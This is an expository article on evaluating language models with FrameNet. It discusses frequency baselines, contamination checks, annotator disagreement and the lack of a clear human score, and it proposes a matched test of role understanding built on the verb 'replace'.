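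FrameNet would suit such a probe well because its labels can distinguish a participant's role in an event from both its position in the sentence and its agency. Researchers could train a probe to find the Buyer in sentences with *buy*, where the Buyer is usually the subject and the agent, and then test it on sentences with *sell*. In *Jerry sold a car to Chuck*, a probe that had learned to find subjects or agents would label Jerry as the Buyer. If it labeled Chuck instead, that would be good evidence that the model represents the Buyer as a distinct role.

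## What can make a FrameNet score misleading?

A model can score well on FrameNet through shortcuts that have little to do with roles, such as always choosing a word's most common frame. It can also lose points on sentences it has interpreted correctly. Researchers have measured only some of these effects.

### Always choosing the most frequent frame

The simplest program for frame identification ignores the sentence and gives each word the frame it evoked most often in the training texts. Hartmann, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2017), in *Out-of-domain FrameNet Semantic Role Labeling*, measured its accuracy at 79.1% on the standard test set for release 1.5. About 10% of the test words are missing from the training texts, so the program has no counts for them. Botschen, Gurevych and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Frame Identification with Multilingual Evaluation*, therefore added a rule that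 if FrameNet's lexicon lists only one frame for a word, the program gives that frame. Accuracy rose to 86.3%.

Llama did worse than this when Chundru and colleagues prompted it without fine-tuning. The table compares scores on release 1.5.

| Method | All targets | Ambiguous targets | Ambiguous targets, F1 averaged over frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent frame | 79.1% | 69.7% | 37.4% |
| Most frequent frame, plus the lexicon | 86.3% | 69.7% | 37.4% |
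| Text-only system by Botschen and colleagues | 88.7% | 74.9% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, best prompt | 83.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| FIDO | 91.3% | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 91.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

The comparison is a little unfair to Llama, because the program learned its frequencies from more than 15,000 labelled targets and Llama was given at most five examples. But a score of 83% is weak evidence that Llama used the sentence to choose the frame. It may have learned each word's most common sense from ordinary text and chosen that. A good check would be to score Llama only on targets whose correct frame isn't the word's most frequent one, since the program gets all of those wrong.

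Ordinary accuracy mostly reflects the common frames, because frame frequencies are very uneven. In Fiumanò and colleagues' ten-language corpus, Causation and Statement are the most common frames, while Explosion occurs once and 151 of FrameNet's 1,221 frames never occur. The last column of the table gives rare frames as much weight as common ones. On that measure, the system by Botschen and colleagues scores 16 points higher than the program, compared with only five points higher on ordinary accuracy.

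A score on ambiguous words depends on how "ambiguous" is defined. Jiang and Riloff, in *Exploiting Definitions for Frame Identification*, point out that some researchers tell the system whether the target is a noun or a verb. This rules out the verb's frames when the target is the noun *cut*, as in a haircut. On FrameNet 1.7, Jiang and Riloff's system, FIDO, scored 83.8% on the words that were still ambiguous with this help and 85.9% on the larger set that is ambiguous without it. That two-point difference is larger than the gap between FIDO and the best system of its kind.

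The frequency program's accuracy drops to 52.3% on YAGS, the collection of informal posts. One reason is that only 27% of the test words there have a single frame and also occur in the training texts, compared with 54% in the standard test. Fine-tuned Llama's 80.7% on YAGS is more impressive than its 91.7% on the standard test, because it beats the frequency program by 28 points on YAGS and by only 13 on the standard test.

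### Guessing roles from grammar and likelihood

*Detecting and Extracting Events from Text Documents* (2016) lists two core elements for the Attack frame, Assailant and Victim. A program that labelled every subject of *attack* as the Assailant and every object as the Victim would be right about nearly every active sentence. In PropBank, a similar rule correctly labels about four-fifths of subjects and objects when the verb is not passive.

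No one seems to have published a comparable figure for FrameNet, although it would be easy to calculate. A program could use the grammatical layers of FrameNet's annotations to count which element of each frame is most often the subject, the object or the phrase after a given preposition, and label new sentences accordingly. It would need no information about meaning beyond the correct frame, which most tests of argument labelling already give the model. Without this figure, it is hard to say how much of a model's F1 requires more than such rules.

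Results from SEMAFOR, the older parser, suggest that the rules would do well on many kinds of text. Hartmann and colleagues gave an improved version of SEMAFOR the gold frames and scored only the roles. Its F1 was 55.2% on the standard test, 57.0% on YAGS and 61.5% on tweets. SEMAFOR relied heavily on grammatical analysis and had trained only on FrameNet's edited prose, yet it scored no lower on informal writing. It had apparently learned something general about roles, most likely the link between position and role.

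A model can also predict a participant's role from what the participant is. The program that labelled roles by analogy did well on gold phrases, apparently without access to the rest of the sentence. A model that combined how likely a participant is to fill a role with its grammatical position could probably do better, and would fail mainly on sentences where the two cues conflict.

### Had the models seen the answers?

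If a model saw the test data during training, which is called contamination, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. Devasier and colleagues argue that the models they tested probably weren't trained on FrameNet's full-text annotations, because FrameNet distributes these as XML files and the models did badly when they had to answer by putting XML tags into the sentence.

This argument has two problems. Devasier and colleagues acknowledge that tagging a sentence is harder than listing phrases, which is enough to explain the low scores. XML was also not always the worst format, since Qwen 2.5-72B did better with XML tags than with a Markdown list.

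FrameNet's files also use a different format from the answers the models had to write, which put tags around the words. The files store each label as a start and end position in the sentence, as can be inferred from Kabbach's cleaning of the release 1.7 data, which removed annotations where these positions were missing or invalid. A model that had memorised the files would therefore have no particular advantage at writing tags.

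The low scores in every format are better evidence against contamination. GPT-4o's best F1 was 59.2%, so it had not memorised most of the gold labels in a form it could use. It could still have seen some of them, along with the definitions and example sentences.

FrameNet could easily have been in the models' training data. Devasier and colleagues note that its terms of use forbid sharing the original data, and they tell readers to request a copy. But Fiumanò and colleagues list the English corpus as openly accessible, and in 2026 they released their combined corpus on GitHub. Models trained after that release are more likely to have the labels in their training data than the models Devasier and colleagues tested.

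Researchers have two better ways to check for contamination. For models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, they can search the data for FrameNet's files, as Spaulding and colleagues did for their own test items. For other models, they can supply the beginning of an annotation file and see whether the model continues it correctly. Positions and identification numbers are hard to guess, so an exact match would be strong evidence of contamination. A failure would be weaker evidence that the model had not been trained on the file, because a model can benefit from text that it cannot reproduce.

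The most convincing check for contamination would use new sentences that trained annotators had labelled under FrameNet's rules. A lower score on these could mean that they were harder, so researchers would also need to run SEMAFOR on both the old and new sentences. If SEMAFOR did equally well on both sets but a language model did worse on the new one, contamination would be the likely reason.

### Correct answers that lose points

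Exact scoring gives no credit for *Goodwill* when the gold label is *to Goodwill*, but people also disagree about such boundaries. Two annotators with linguistic training labeled YAGS independently, and Hartmann and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.70 for where phrases start and end, and 0.62 for role names when the boundaries matched. A model as good as either annotator would lose many points on both boundaries and role names.

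Unfamiliar label names can also lower a score. Fine-tuned Phi-4 did much worse on frame elements that had not appeared in its training data, and Devasier and colleagues suggest that such models may not sufficiently encode frame-semantic knowledge. But Phi-4 might represent a participant's role correctly without having learned which label FrameNet uses for it. Replacing the unfamiliar names with plain descriptions, such as "the person who loses the job", would help separate the two explanations.

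A model can lose points for finding an argument that the annotators left out. In a set of tweets that three people labelled independently, one annotator marked 1,704 roles and another marked 1,399. If a model gave exactly the first annotator's answers and researchers scored them against the second's, at most 1,399 of the 1,704 could count as right, even if the two annotators agreed on every role they both marked. That would limit the model's precision to 82% and its F1 to 90%.

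FrameNet's full texts have similar gaps. Kabbach treated targets that have a frame but no labelled frame elements as incomplete and removed them from the training data, but did not list this among the changes to the test data. If such targets remain in the test data, every argument a model finds for them counts as a mistake.

Finally, some frames are very hard to tell apart. Both FIDO and fine-tuned Llama chose the wrong frame for *agreement* in a sentence about Syria and the European Union resolving a trade dispute *with agreement on a wmd clause*. The candidates include one frame for having an agreement and another for making one. FrameNet's definitions of the word in these two frames are identical except that one begins with "a". Hartmann and colleagues give the similar example of *different*, which can evoke Similarity or Identicality, and a single sentence may not be enough to decide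 which.

### Judging the gold labels again

Having people judge the gold labels again is the best way to find out how often they are wrong. *A Crowdsourced Frame Disambiguation Corpus with Ambiguity* (2019) summarises an earlier experiment by the same team, in which crowd workers chose frames for 433 FrameNet sentences. Their combined answers mostly agreed with the experts' (an F1 of at least 67%), and the researchers thought the workers were right in some of the disagreements. Many disagreements came from vague or overlapping frame definitions, or from sentences that gave too little information. The team concludes that allowing only one correct frame per word often makes the gold labels arbitrary.

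That experiment compared people with each other. Devasier and colleagues did the closest equivalent for language models when they reviewed a small random sample of Phi-4's answers on YAGS. They don't report how many answers they checked, so readers can't use the sample to correct the score.

Anyone who does this at a larger scale should review a random sample of all the answers, not only the model's errors. Reviewing only the errors can raise a score but never lower it, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong gold label still counts as right. The reviewers should not know which answers came from the model and which from FrameNet. The dictionary-sense test that Philippov and colleagues corrected shows that the effort can be worthwhile.

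### Why there is no clear human score

FrameNet has only one set of labels for its full texts. Botschen and colleagues say this makes it hard to estimate how well one person would do on the test. Hartmann and colleagues report human figures for YAGS and tweets but none for the standard test.

The available figures for annotator agreement vary considerably. Two annotators gave the same frame for 96% of targets on YAGS, 88% in the project outside Berkeley, and 84% on the tweets. The YAGS result is puzzling because Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.76 for the same frame labels. Two people choosing from hundreds of frames would seldom agree by chance, so the correction cannot explain the gap. The two measures may differ in how they treat words that one annotator left without a frame, but Hartmann and colleagues do not say.

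A model may also be unable to reach the human score. Of the 2,093 test targets in YAGS, 122 have a gold frame that FrameNet's lexicon does not list for the word. FIDO chooses only from the listed frames, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 94%, however well it interprets the posts.

On the standard test, fine-tuned models score about 92%, higher than the agreement between people in two of the three projects. This doesn't show that the models understand the sentences better than people do, because they trained on thousands of labels from FrameNet's own staff and could learn the staff's habits, including arbitrary ones. To get a fair human score, several trained people would have to label the test sentences again without seeing the existing answers.

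### Precautions in recent tests

A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Two recent studies of language models took precautions that FrameNet tests could adopt.

Yano and Sasano ran FrameBench with five wordings of the instructions. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed (a standard deviation of 0.2 points), but Gemma 4 E4B without reasoning averaged 82.5% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Testing only one wording could have made Gemma look excellent or poor. Devasier and colleagues compared their models using one handwritten prompt and one run per experiment, so small differences between the prompted models may not mean much.

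Denning and colleagues controlled the sentences by swapping the roles of two people who could each plausibly have done the action. They also caution that a correct answer to a prompt can come from a memorised template or a shallow rule, so researchers should vary the prompt and the sentences before concluding what a model represents.

### A matched test for *replace*

FrameNet's entry for *replace* could be used to build such a test. Its core elements are Agent, Old and New. In the most familiar pattern, the Agent is the subject, the Old is the object and the New comes after *with*. Suppose each test sentence describes an editor changing an illustration in a book, and is followed by the question *Which is in the book now, the map or the photo?* The table shows the right answers and how well two simple rules would do.

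| Sentence | In the book now | Rule: choose the last item mentioned | Rule: the object of the verb is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The editor replaced the map with the photo.* | Photo | Right | Right |
| *The editor replaced the photo with the map.* | Map | Right | Right |
| *The photo is what the editor replaced the map with.* | Photo | Wrong | Right |
| *The map is what the editor replaced the photo with.* | Map | Wrong | Right |
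| *The editor substituted the photo for the map.* | Photo | Wrong | Wrong |
| *The editor substituted the map for the photo.* | Map | Wrong | Wrong |

The first two sentences use the same words and syntax but swap the roles of the photo and the map. A model that always answers "photo", or that rates photos as likelier than maps in books, gets only one right. But a model that always picks the last item mentioned gets both right, so the next two sentences keep the verb and change the word order. The last two use *substitute*, whose object is the new item, to catch a model that treats the object of any verb of replacement as the thing removed.

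A model should get credit only if it answers all six correctly. Guessing would achieve that once in 64 attempts on average, and following either rule in the table never would. Researchers could build many sets by changing the nouns, as long as either item could plausibly replace the other.

This design removes most of the problems with FrameNet's own sentences. The model chooses between two given answers, so it doesn't need to identify phrase boundaries or know the role names Old and New. Nobody has to decide which arguments to annotate or which of two similar frames is right. The sentences can be new, which rules out memorised labels, and researchers can write more if the first ones end up in training data.

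The test does not provide a human score, but one is easy to obtain because people can answer the question without any training in FrameNet. They should answer it before any model does, because people may interpret the sentences differently. For example, English speakers who say *substituted the map with the photo* might read the last two sentences differently from other speakers.

Wrong answers would still be hard to interpret, because a model might identify the roles but have trouble with the unusual word order or with the question. Correct answers would show that it can link these two verbs to their participants, which is only a small part of what FrameNet records. In FrameNet's own texts, a model also has to find the participants in longer sentences and notice when one is missing, whereas in this test all three are always present.
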